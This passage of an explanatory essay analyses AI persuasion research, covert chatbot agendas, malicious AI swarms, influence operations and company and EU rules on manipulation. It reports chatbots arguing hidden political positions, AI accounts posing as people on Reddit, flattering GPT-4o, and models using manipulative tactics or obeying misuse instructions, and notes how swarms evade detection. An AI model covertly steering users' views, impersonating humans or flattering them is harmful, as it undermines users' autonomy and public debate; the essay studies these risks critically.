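The hidden instruction allowed the chatbot to raise the policy at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

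Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (plausible range about zero to 0.069), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to winning over 1 and 21 people in 100, respectively.

### Reach and strength

A campaign's average effect is the share of people it reaches multiplied by its effect on them. The covert campaign reached a small share of people and had little effect on those it reached.

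The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, it had reached a third of its targets. The researchers then gave everyone a news story about the economy and some suggested topics, to create more openings for the chatbot to bring up basic income, and by the end 60% had seen at least one mention. When only mentions that argued for the assigned side are counted, the hidden instruction raised the share of people reached by 51 percentage points.

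Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 per person reached. If the covert message had worked as well as the open conversation, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18. Limited reach therefore roughly halved the effect, and the weaker message reduced the remainder to about a fifth.

The message was unsurprisingly weak. Sentences that named the policy totaled a median of 54 words in covert conversations and 212 in open ones. People whose earlier conversations suggested they would give the chatbot more openings heard its arguments more often but weren't any more persuaded.

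Timing also exaggerates the contrast. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some of the covert messages were weeks old. If the effect had faded as quickly as GPT-4o's did in the 2025 experiments, about 0.14 would have remained after a month, which is four times the covert effect rather than ten. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey to check how long the effects lasted, but they cancelled it because the first result was so small, so nobody measured how quickly the open conversation's effect faded.

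An earlier test on the same service suggests that secrecy wasn't the main obstacle to persuasion. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. The chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health with half of them, and it gave the others a balanced account. The hidden instruction shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect on attitudes to basic income, so a chatbot with a secret agenda can apparently persuade people once they are discussing the relevant subject.

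In ordinary use, people usually don't discuss politics with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026. A company could make its chatbot raise politics more often, but users might notice. Even with this cautious instruction, people were slightly more likely to say the chatbot was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it.

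The result is reassuring about the threat of a company quietly adding a political opinion to a general-purpose assistant. It is less reassuring about a chatbot that people consult for advice on how to vote. A company could also train a model to be persuasive, which may work better than adding a paragraph to its instructions.

### What the participants agreed to

Before joining, participants learned how long the study would last, what it paid and that they might come across persuasive information. The disclosure, as the researchers describe it, didn't say what that information would be about, and it doesn't seem to have told people that the assistant they were using for trip planning and personal finance would try to persuade them.

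That is much more consent than Facebook or the Zurich team obtained. But participants could easily take "persuasive information" to mean an advertisement or a news article. Someone might accept those and still object to a hidden instruction based on their political views.

Review boards at Yale and Columbia judged the study exempt. The paper doesn't specify which exemption applied, and eight weeks is much longer than the few hours that HHS's advisers had in mind for brief, harmless interventions. Still, the risk from a sentence or two about basic income seems low. The researchers also set up alerts for sensitive or unsafe conversations, which was sensible because people might use the service to discuss anything.

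The test about social media was harder to justify. The chatbot had instructions not to mention any harms unless asked, though it had to drop the argument if someone was in distress. Eight weeks later, people who had used that version were still a little less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. A parent's belief about what scientists think might affect whether they give a child a phone.

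The paper mentions no debriefing. Once the final survey was over and the second one cancelled, there was no scientific reason to keep the subject secret. A message explaining what the chatbot had argued, with a fair account of the other side, would have taken little effort.

A better consent form would ask people to agree in advance to a limited deception. It could say: "During this study, the chatbot may try to change your mind about a political issue. We will tell you which one at the end." This would make some people more suspicious. Researchers could measure how much more by randomly giving half the participants this wording and the other half something vaguer. The comparison would give them evidence of how much consent distorts results, which both sides of the argument over covert research have mostly had to guess.

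### Compared with the Reddit experiment

The effects found in the two experiments aren't comparable because the settings and measures were too different. People on r/changemyview ask strangers to argue with them, while users of an assistant may only want a recipe. The Zurich team counted public awards for changing someone's mind, whereas the later study used a survey.

Neither setting was perfectly natural. The Reddit experiment used a real forum, though an unusual one. Participants in the later study chose what to talk about but were paid to talk. Both teams hid their purpose, but the Zurich team also posed as people with invented lives. Participants in the later study always knew they were talking to a chatbot, so they couldn't mistake it for a trauma counsellor or a fellow survivor.

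The experiment with consent also produced better evidence. It had a randomised control group, and about 81% of each group answered the final survey. The Zurich team lost more than half its posts and had no randomised comparison with humans. Consent helped directly, because researchers in touch with their participants can ask them what they think before and after the experiment.

Nobody has answered the Zurich team's exact question of how persuasive disguised AI accounts are on a public forum. But the comparison with expert debaters shows how persuasive AI is when people don't know what they are talking to, and the eight-week study shows how much its influence shrinks in everyday use. To study a forum, researchers could ask the moderators first, then recruit members who agree that some replies over the next few months may come from AI. They would know less about members who refused, but this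 loss is smaller than the one the Zurich team suffered from deleted posts.

The eight-week study provides the best evidence against the argument for covert research. The same pool of volunteers, who had all given the same consent, changed their views ten times as much in an assigned conversation as in ordinary use. Consent can't explain that difference, which came from what people were doing when the message arrived. Researchers can make that activity realistic without hiding the study.

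### Social challenge studies

In a medical challenge study, researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers to test a vaccine or learn how a disease develops. In *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to research that deliberately exposes people or communities to risks such as deception, misinformation or loss of privacy. They want researchers to treat exposure as a dose, deciding in advance how often people will encounter the harmful material and how strong it will be.

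Even an ordinary survey can change what participants believe. Sen and colleagues cite an experiment in which asking people whether they agreed with conspiracy theories raised belief in them by 3%. The effect mostly disappeared when the question also offered another explanation.

Their framework has twelve headings. These are the most useful for comparing the two experiments:

| Question | Reddit experiment | Eight-week study |
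|---|---|---|
| Could a less harmful study have answered the question? | Largely | Probably not nearly as well |
| Did participants agree? | No | Yes, in general terms |
| How strong was the dose? | Full arguments, some with invented trauma | A sentence or two at a time |
| Could people leave? | Not knowingly | Yes |
| Did they learn the truth? | Yes, through the moderators | The paper mentions no debriefing |
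| Who else might be affected? | Other readers and the forum itself | People the participants talked to |

The Reddit experiment fails on consent and dose, and does badly on alternatives. When individual consent is impossible, the framework suggests seeking approval from a platform or its moderators, which the Zurich team that ran the experiment didn't do. The eight-week study does much better but falls short on debriefing, whereas the Zurich team at least intended to tell people about the experiment.

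In medicine, researchers may be able to show that no other method would work. Sen and colleagues accept that social scientists nearly always have an alternative, such as a simulation or a survey, so they ask whether it would provide equally valid and realistic knowledge. A determined researcher can always say it would not. The Zurich team, for example, could have written that only a covert experiment on a real forum shows what happens in a covert campaign there. A review board should therefore ask how much more knowledge the riskier design would provide, and whether that difference alone is worth the harm.

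The framework also gives no method for weighing its headings against each other. It is a good checklist for a board that has never reviewed a study with bots, but two boards could fill it in identically and reach opposite decisions.

### What remains unmeasured

Some gaps in the evidence exist because the experiments were ethical. Researchers can put £1 at stake but not someone's savings. They should also exclude people who are especially easy to harm, so the results are weak evidence of how a chatbot affects a lonely person who has confided in it for a year. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and romance among the settings they didn't test. Studies of consenting people who already use such products could fill part of this gap without creating new attachments.

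None of these experiments measured how influence passes from one person to another. Someone who changes their mind about basic income may argue with a sister or post about it online. If each person passed on a tenth of their own change to each of five close friends, the total effect would be 50% larger. The eight-week study would have missed that increase because it surveyed only the people who used the chatbot. In Facebook's voting experiments, the estimated effect through friends was larger than the direct one. Political opinions may spread less easily than turnout, or friends may talk the person out of the new opinion.

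Researchers could test whether a chatbot's persuasion spreads from its user to their friends by recruiting groups of friends, giving the chatbot to one member of each group and surveying the rest. Everyone in the group would have to consent, so the friends would also know that somebody might be trying to change their minds.

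## Groups of AI agents inside human networks

A chatbot talking to one person has to persuade them by argument, but someone who controls a hundred accounts may only need to make an opinion look common. People reasonably treat agreement among independent sources as evidence. If five neighbours who don't know each other all say a restaurant made them ill, most people would avoid it without asking for proof.

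### Counting one voice many times

Suppose you think a new road is as likely to help your town as not, and each person you ask has a 60% chance of being right. Each person in favour multiplies the odds that the road would help by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Five independent people in favour therefore raise the odds from even to about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%. If the five are instead accounts run by one operator who would praise the road whether or not it would help, the probability stays at 50%.

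Most real cases lie somewhere between these extremes. If *n* people's errors have an average correlation of *r*, their average opinion is only as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent people. With a correlation of just 0.1, 100 people are worth about nine, and no number of them is worth more than ten. Real crowds have this problem too, since neighbours read the same news, but fake accounts make it much worse.

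Groups of AI agents can also reverse a visible majority. If 24 residents comment against a proposed road and 16 in favour, 60% are opposed. If an operator adds 20 supportive accounts, the count becomes 36 to 24 in favour, so 60% now seem to support the road, although nobody has changed their mind.

It is less clear that a message works better merely because it comes from several accounts. In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, Usman and Williamson (2026) showed simulated users the same number of hostile posts from either one account or four. Four accounts were no more reliably persuasive than one. But a false consensus is supposed to work by making several accounts appear to agree in the same feed, and each simulated user saw only one hostile post per round. The simulated users were also language models, which may not respond to apparent agreement as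 people do.

### Malicious swarms

The best-known warning about such groups is Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that:

- keep their identities and memories over time;
- work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content;
- adapt in real time to people's responses and the platform's signals;
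- need little human oversight;
- can operate on several platforms.

They call the harms conditional, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

| Claimed harm | Documented | Projected |
|---|---|---|
| False consensus | Operators have run fake personas and news sites | People adopt a view because agents in many communities make it seem popular |
| Corrupted training data | The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network repeats articles across hundreds of little-read sites, apparently to feed them to AI models | Future models repeat the stories as fact |
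| Harassment | No case of a swarm doing this | Thousands of personas drive journalists or politicians out of public life |
| Lost trust | Some people are moving to private groups | Public discussion shrinks as people stop believing that others are real |
| Weakened institutions | No case | Doubts about courts and election officials make it acceptable to postpone a vote |

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues also cite evidence against the most alarming predictions. In the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposure to its posts, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues reply that the campaign also aimed to spread distrust, and that AI removes the limits of a human workforce.

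That reply is only partly convincing. AI makes posts easier to write, but the Russian campaign was limited at least partly by distribution, and ten times as many posts might just reach the same 1% of users ten times as often. A swarm would do better only if its agents could trick the platform into recommending them or join communities that the older accounts never reached.

Nobody has clearly documented a fully autonomous swarm operating at scale, according to Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*. They describe four levels of automation. At the first level, people use AI to write content, and at the second, they use it to run sets of distinct personas. At the third, agents adjust a campaign with less supervision, and at the fourth, they revise its intermediate goals themselves. They expect mixed teams of people and AI to come before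 fully autonomous swarms, because people supply local knowledge, trusted accounts and fluency in languages that models handle badly.

### Bots in groups of people

In 2017 Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis placed three simple bots in online groups with 17 people. Each player had to choose a colour different from their neighbours' colours. Groups often got stuck because every player was making a sensible local choice. Bots that held well-connected positions and acted randomly 10% of the time cut the median time to a solution by more than half. These bots also changed how people played with each other, so the bots' influence spread beyond their immediate neighbours.

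Those bots helped people solve a puzzle with a correct answer, but Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a task without one in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*. In groups of 24, random pairs described the same abstract shape over 40 rounds, and each player saw their partner's description and a score for how similar it was to their own. The researchers varied how many players were language models.

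| AI agents out of 24 | Similarity of final descriptions (1 = identical) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 0.59 |
| 18 | 0.73 |

Groups with 3 agents and groups with 18 agreed about equally well, but they settled on different descriptions. Those with 3 agents used words like "rabbit" and "sit", while those with 18 used words like "triangle" and "asymmetrical", and the people in them were less happy with the result. The agents didn't need to argue for their descriptions, because their similar training meant they started close together, and they changed their wording less than people did.

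The exact numbers deserve little weight because each condition seems to have had only one group, and its 24 members spent 40 rounds copying each other, so they are not independent observations. When the researchers repeated the eight-agent test with a weaker model, similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.73. They attribute the rise to the model, but two groups could also differ by chance. It is too early to advise designers, as the researchers do, to keep the share of agents low to preserve human authorship.

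People were generally less willing to adopt a description if they thought it came from an AI. Chen and colleagues conclude that hiding an agent's identity removes a natural protection. That is plausible, but people made these guesses in a questionnaire afterwards, so they may have guessed "AI" because they disliked a description. Randomly labelling partners as human or AI would show whether the belief itself makes people less willing to adopt a description.

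### How many agents it takes to change a convention

Other researchers study groups made up entirely of language models. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), pairs of agents chose a name from a list and earned a reward if they chose the same one. Groups of 24 soon agreed on one name. The researchers then added agents that always used the same alternative name, to see how many it took to make everyone else switch.

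The share of committed agents needed to change a group's convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the names. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found in *Indirect tipping* that the threshold also depends on the direction of change. In one model, 3% of agents could replace one convention with another, but reversing the change took more than 63%. Under 10% of routes through an intermediate convention required fewer committed agents in total than a direct change.

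A system's resistance to one change is therefore poor evidence that it will resist another. The human threshold is also easier to reach online, where an operator can create a minority out of fake accounts. In a discussion with 30 regular members, ten fake accounts make up a quarter of the participants.

These games make people and models look easier to sway than they are in politics, because players lose nothing by switching names and gain by matching another player's choice.

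### Campaigns that used AI

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its Claude models. The company rated their spread on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for content confined to one community on one platform, to 6. These five profiled people or ran networks of accounts:

| Operation | Profiling or network | Spread |
|---|---|---|
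| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | Voter data covering all 222 constituencies; about 1,000 fake accounts | 2 |
| Iranian opposition campaign | Profiles of people inside Iran, some with arrest histories; an AI posing as a real activist to his contacts | 2 |
| Campaign linked to United Arab Emirates officials | Files on European lawmakers and journalists; about 300 accounts | 3 |
| Fake local news from a French advertising agency | About 70 sites and 8,913 articles; over 250 commenting accounts | 2 |
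| Kenyan political posts | Batches of 50 posts made to look spontaneous | 1 |

Most of the content Anthropic found attracted little or no real engagement. The highest rating Anthropic gave was a 4, for a Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic that broadcast its material daily on an FM station. The Malaysian platform's dashboard showed millions of views for one official's account, but Anthropic couldn't verify this, and the software was built to inflate such figures.

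This record is limited to operations that used Anthropic's models, and Anthropic stopped some of them before they could reach an audience. The scale measures how far content spread, not whether anyone believed it. The people inside Iran who confided in a fake activist could be in danger even though the campaign rated only a 2.

Other investigators have also found networks that post a lot but reach few people. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) describes a Russian network that used more than 1,000 accounts to produce about 150,000 reposts in three days that October. Individual posts drew little real engagement, and X soon removed about three-quarters of the reposts. Alethea doesn't describe the accounts as AI-run, so the case mainly shows that a high volume of posts isn't enough to attract attention.

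Some operators use the authority of real people instead of inventing a crowd of fake ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes a Russia-linked research institute, built with ChatGPT, that listed real experts who had never agreed to join. Its posts reached few people.

The most detailed account of profiling comes from leaked documents of the Chinese company GoLaxy, which Goldstein and Benson published in *The GoLaxy Documents*. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, the documents include files on about 2,000 American public figures and 117 members of Congress, and describe AI personas designed for individual targets. SC Media reports that the company's system can map networks. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that the documents suggest operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The Cipher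 Brief (2025) reports that GoLaxy denies planning influence operations against US leaders.

None of these accounts measures how many people the personas reached. Brett Goldstein told Vanderbilt University (2025) that tailoring messages to individuals "hasn't been done before", but Cambridge Analytica sold something similar a decade earlier. Its files were much less impressive than its advertising. In experiments with consenting participants, tailoring added little to an AI's persuasiveness. The files could still be useful for harassment or for deciding whom to approach.

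AI seems to help propagandists produce more. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a site with ties to Russia that published more articles after it began using generative AI. A survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, points out that it is still unclear whether such campaigns change public opinion.

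### Harm to a group

Most safeguards for research and AI deal with one person or one model at a time. Suppose 50 agents each post "I live here and I like the plan" on a town forum. A tester who examines one agent finds a short, polite comment that uses no pressure and persuades almost nobody. The agent lies about living there, but most of the harm comes from the other 49 agents, which the tester doesn't examine.

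Testing a single model can also miss behaviour that appears only in groups. Ashery and colleagues found that some models showed no preference between two names when tested alone, but groups of them reliably settled on one. The preference developed as the agents built up different memories of earlier rounds.

Individual consent has a similar gap, because a forum member can agree to talk to a bot but can't agree on behalf of everyone who will trust the forum less afterwards. On r/changemyview, that loss of trust affected members who had never talked to the researchers' accounts. It can also hurt real people whom others accuse of being bots. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues note that some operators may even want to be exposed, because exposure also spreads distrust.

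To measure such harm, researchers would have to randomise whole communities and track outcomes such as how many members stay, whether they still answer strangers and how much their views vary. They would need many communities. Suppose an experiment covers 20 forums of 1,000 people, and the correlation between members of the same forum is 0.05. By the earlier formula, the 20,000 participants give only as much information as about 390 independent ones. Researchers could start with small communities set up for the purpose, where every member has agreed that some undisclosed bots may take part for a while.

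### Defences and anonymous speech

Platforms usually find coordinated accounts by looking for behaviour too similar to be a coincidence. This still catches careless operators. The French agency's sites were detectable because they published almost identical articles within three minutes, and the accounts Alethea found posted in bursts timed to the second. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) warns that AI removes many of these repetitive patterns. An agent can give each account its own style and schedule.

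A platform can look for coordinated fake accounts without asking anyone for identification, but it has to watch which accounts act together, which could expose activists who organise in secret. It may also flag real protesters, because they post similar things at the same time. If only a small share of accounts are fake, most flags may be wrong even with an accurate detector, as with software that looks for people at risk of suicide. A platform should therefore use flags to slow the spread of posts while someone checks, and let people appeal, rather than ban accounts automatically.

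*Proof of personhood* is a way to show that a human controls an account. Requiring an identity document, the crudest version, would silence some dissidents, whistleblowers and Reddit users, and millions of people have no such document. Biometric checks create a different privacy risk.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues suggest letting people post anonymously after verification. In one possible design, an outside organisation checks once that you are a person and gives you a cryptographic credential. A website can then confirm that the credential is valid, and that nobody has already used it there, without learning your name. But if each person could have only one account, someone who uses one for work and another to discuss an abusive partner would lose the second. Operators could also rent credentials from real people or hijack verified accounts.

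Labelling bots harms anonymous speakers much less, because a label can mark an account as automated without naming its owner. Labels help people judge honest services, but malicious operators will leave them off, and readers may then trust unlabelled accounts too much. A strict rule could also label someone a bot for using AI to translate their own opinion.

False consensus depends on how many people appear to agree, so platforms could ask for proof of personhood only where they count people, as in polls, likes and the rankings based on them. Anyone could still comment without a credential, including an abuse survivor who wants to stay anonymous. A hundred fake accounts would add nothing to the counts, but they could still fill a page with comments, so the platform would also need to look for coordination there.

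## Company thresholds and laws on AI manipulation

Labels and account checks apply once someone is using a model. AI companies can also test a model for manipulation before they release it, and the European Union has banned some manipulative AI systems. Most of these rules apply to serious harm or very capable models, so they can miss a small influence on millions of people.

### From a test result to a release

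A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy naming the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches them. The procedure in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is fairly typical:

1. The company works out how a model could cause severe harm, and defines the lowest level of capability that would make this possible. It calls this a *critical capability level*.
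2. Before the first public release of a new frontier model, it runs early-warning tests.
3. If the results reach an alert threshold, which is meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level, experts examine how close the model is.
4. If the model has reached the critical level, the company adds safeguards, such as monitoring or training the model to refuse certain requests. It also writes a *safety case*, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.
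5. A governance body inside the company decides whether to release the model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has similar steps. A group of company leaders reviews the test results and recommends what to do, OpenAI's top leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

Both companies can also take their competitors into account. Google DeepMind may judge that a release adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have weaker safeguards. That is reasonable for one company, but if several do it, each can release a persuasive model because the others have. OpenAI partly addresses this by promising that if it relaxes its safeguards for this reason, it will say so publicly and stay more protective than the competitor.

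### OpenAI drops persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion as one of its main risks, but the company removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. The new version covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A risk must also meet five criteria, including that the harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion didn't meet the criteria, but didn't specify which ones it failed. It also wrote that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI said it would rely instead on its ban on using its products for political campaigning and on investigations of misuse.

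The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. The old framework's highest level described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. He argued that society couldn't cope with such a model even with advance warning, and that a company should track a risk long before it becomes a problem.

Mowshowitz also reported that o3, one of OpenAI's own models, had recommended restoring persuasion as at least a "research category", and that recommendation seems right. OpenAI created these categories for capabilities that don't meet its five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. It moved nuclear and radiological risks into this group in the same revision. Doing the same with persuasion would have committed the company to developing better tests without delaying any release.

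According to Fortune (2025), former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler objected that the company had stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. OpenAI's framework still calls for new tests if the company has reason to expect a big gain in capability. But a customer could fine-tune a model specifically to change minds, and the framework doesn't track persuasion, so it gives OpenAI no reason to treat that as a dangerous gain.

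Manipulation has since returned in another document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with European and Californian rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation beside cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. It sets three tiers of capability for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". The company prefers to monitor how people use a model after release rather than test the model beforehand.

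Monitoring makes sense for influence operations because an operator's accounts and behaviour often reveal more than any single message. It works much less well when the influence comes from the company's own training or instructions, because there is no suspicious customer to find.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind, by contrast, announced a critical capability level for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). A model reaches this level if it can, through its interactions, "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this would reasonably be expected to add harm on a severe scale.

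The April 2026 revision kept this definition and still called it exploratory. It also introduced lower "tracked" levels to catch significant harm before it becomes severe. It set none for manipulation, although a lower level would suit a risk that is likely to grow gradually.

The company recommends only moderately strict security for a model that reaches the manipulation threshold, because it argues that the harm would develop slowly and that society could defend itself. This is plausible for a conspicuous propaganda campaign, but less so for a gradual change in opinion that nobody has noticed.

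Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how the threshold works in practice. The test it describes resembled Akbulut and colleagues' larger study. Some of the 610 consenting participants in the UK talked to a model that could use manipulative tactics to persuade them, and the others read flashcards. The researchers compared the two groups' changes in opinion and willingness to sign a petition or donate.

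Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used manipulative tactics more often than the older model, even when it wasn't instructed to persuade anyone. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was not close to the alert threshold.

The greater use of manipulative tactics barely affected that decision. The company distinguishes between harm caused by the process of manipulation, which undermines a person's ability to decide for themselves, and harm caused by its outcome. Its framework covers only outcomes, so a model could try to manipulate people much more often and still pass if the attempts didn't work.

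A finding of "no significant difference" is also weak reassurance from a study this small. Suppose 421 people talked to each model, and about half of them would have supported a policy anyway. A simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 10 percentage points, but would often miss a smaller one. If each of five new models were 3 points more effective than the last, the total gain would be 15 points, but the company might never find a significant difference between one model and the next. Comparing every model with the same flashcards helps to prevent this gradual increase, provided the company acts on the total.

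Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also assesses the model against the manipulation threshold and includes independent outside testing. Its chapter on safeguards against misuse has headings for cyber attacks and for chemical and biological weapons, but none for manipulation.

### A codeword game

Other companies do less. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but made no commitments about them because it thought the capability was too poorly understood.

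xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) does include a manipulation test, but without any people. Grok had to trick another AI model into saying a codeword within 15 turns, without using the word itself or letting the other model guess it. It won 8% of the games, compared with 13% for Grok 4, and xAI concluded that its persuasive abilities posed no significant risk.

A model could be very bad at a codeword game and still be very good at arguing about taxes. In experiments with consenting participants, AI's main advantage over human persuaders was its ability to produce a lot of information quickly, which is of little use in such a game.

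Two other results in xAI's document are more informative. When users with opposite beliefs asked the same question, Grok gave substantially different answers in 35% of cases, about the same as Grok 4. When its standing instructions encouraged misuse, it complied in 32% of tests, twice Grok 4's rate. xAI attributes the increase to the model getting better at following instructions. Researchers used hidden instructions to make a chatbot argue against its users' views for eight weeks, so this weakness may matter more than the codeword score.

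### The European ban

The EU's AI Act has prohibited certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. Article 5 applies only if a case has all of these elements:

- *An AI system.* Someone sells it, puts it into service or uses it.
- *A forbidden technique.* The system works below people's awareness, or is purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
- *Distorted behaviour.* The aim or the effect is to change what a person or group does by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
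- *A different decision.* People decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
- *Significant harm.* The decision causes significant harm to them, to someone else or to a group, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. Like the first, it requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but it doesn't require a manipulative technique. The vulnerability has to come from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. An anxious personality doesn't count, so only the first ban could apply to a political consultancy that targeted anxious voters.

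The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban on manipulation has not yet led to a well-known case, so it is unclear how regulators and courts will interpret words such as "appreciably" and "significant".

### Emotions, faces and disclosure

The Act also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre, for example, can't use software to judge whether its staff sound cheerful. Elsewhere, organisations that use emotion recognition must generally tell the people exposed to it. But the Act's definition of emotion recognition covers only systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so it excludes a chatbot that works out from the text of a user's messages that they are lonely.

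Its ban on sorting people by sensitive traits has the same limit. The ban applies when a company uses AI to infer someone's sexual orientation from their face, but not from their Facebook Likes. Data protection law may still restrict inferences from Likes, but the person exposed is unlikely to care which kind of data the company used.

Since August 2026, companies have also had to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to AI, unless it is obvious. Those who publish deepfakes must label them as artificial. Those who publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Companies must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, though the EU gave systems already on the market a few extra months.

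These duties would help people who might mistake a bot for a person. But they don't require a chatbot to reveal that it has instructions to promote an opinion, information that is much more useful to someone who already knows they are using AI.

### The Code of Practice

The Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Developers can show that they are doing so by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. It names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every company signing its safety chapter must consider. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed that chapter, while Meta refused.

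The Code's description of manipulation includes distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It is therefore better suited than Article 5 to small harms spread across many people. But companies can largely choose how to measure the risk, so one signatory can run experiments with hundreds of people while another uses a codeword game. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but not yet for manipulation. Its examples of manipulation are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, which leaves out unintended bias.

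### One small push, four million times

Suppose a country with ten million voters holds a referendum on building nuclear power stations. Four million of the voters use the same chatbot, which picked up a slight bias towards nuclear power during training. It mentions the subject rarely and briefly, and persuades one user in a hundred, about the same proportion as the hidden instruction persuaded in the eight-week study.

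If everyone votes, 40,000 people switch sides, and a proposal that would have lost by 49.7% to 50.3% wins by 50.1% to 49.9%. No user has suffered serious harm, and most haven't changed their minds.

The chatbot would probably pass Google DeepMind's test. A referendum could count as a high-stakes context, but a model that changes one mind in a hundred doesn't change beliefs "substantially". The test also measures how persuasive a model is when told to persuade, not whether it leans one way in ordinary use. Researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 1 percentage point with a simple comparison.

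OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* doesn't track persuasion. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* gives a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses as an example of severe harm. Manipulation spread across four million unremarkable conversations would be hard to count as a single incident.

Article 5 probably wouldn't cover the chatbot either. A bias that arose by accident is hard to call "purposefully" manipulative, and a sentence or two about nuclear power doesn't appreciably impair anyone's judgement. Although the Act recognises harm to groups, and its preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time, a regulator would still have to show that people had lost some of their ability to decide and that voting for a nuclear power station was significantly harmful. The disclosure rules wouldn't help, because everyone already knows they are talking to a chatbot.

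Adding up individual harms therefore doesn't work, because the harm to each person is close to zero. The problem is that all the small effects favor the same side. Suppose 1,000 newspaper columnists each win over 40 voters, and each columnist is equally likely to support either side. They also change 40,000 minds, but most of these changes cancel out, leaving one side with a typical net gain of about 1,300 votes (40 × √1,000), compared with the chatbot's 40,000.

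A company could measure this directly by recruiting about 80,000 volunteers, or 2% of the chatbot's users in that country, and randomly giving half of them a version trained or instructed to be more balanced. Surveys before and after would show whether the two groups' opinions had diverged. The most important figure is the average shift in one direction multiplied by the number of users, compared with the margin that usually decides a vote.

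A shift would be a reason to read the conversations for signs of manipulation. It wouldn't prove manipulation, since the chatbot might have corrected a common mistake about nuclear waste.

### Would today's rules have caught earlier failures?

The company frameworks would have missed nearly all the earlier cases, most of which didn't involve a frontier model. They would probably have missed the recent ones too. The frameworks call for a new assessment when a model becomes more capable, but OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update and the altered instructions that made Grok talk about "white genocide" changed a model's behavior without making it more capable. On r/changemyview, the Zurich team used ordinary models and told one of them that the forum's users had consented.

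The EU's AI Act would do somewhat better, if all of these cases happened in the EU today.

| Past case | Likely result under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Facebook withholds emotional posts | Missed, because significant harm would be hard to show |
| Cambridge Analytica scores voters' personalities | Probably missed, because personality isn't a listed vulnerability |
| Software guesses sexual orientation from photos | Caught if someone uses it on real people, though pure research may be exempt |
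| Samaritans Radar looks for distress in tweets | Missed, because text isn't biometric data |
| AI accounts pose as people on Reddit | Caught by the disclosure duty, unless the research exemption applies |
| GPT-4o flatters its users | Uncertain, because the flattery was unintended and the harm varied |
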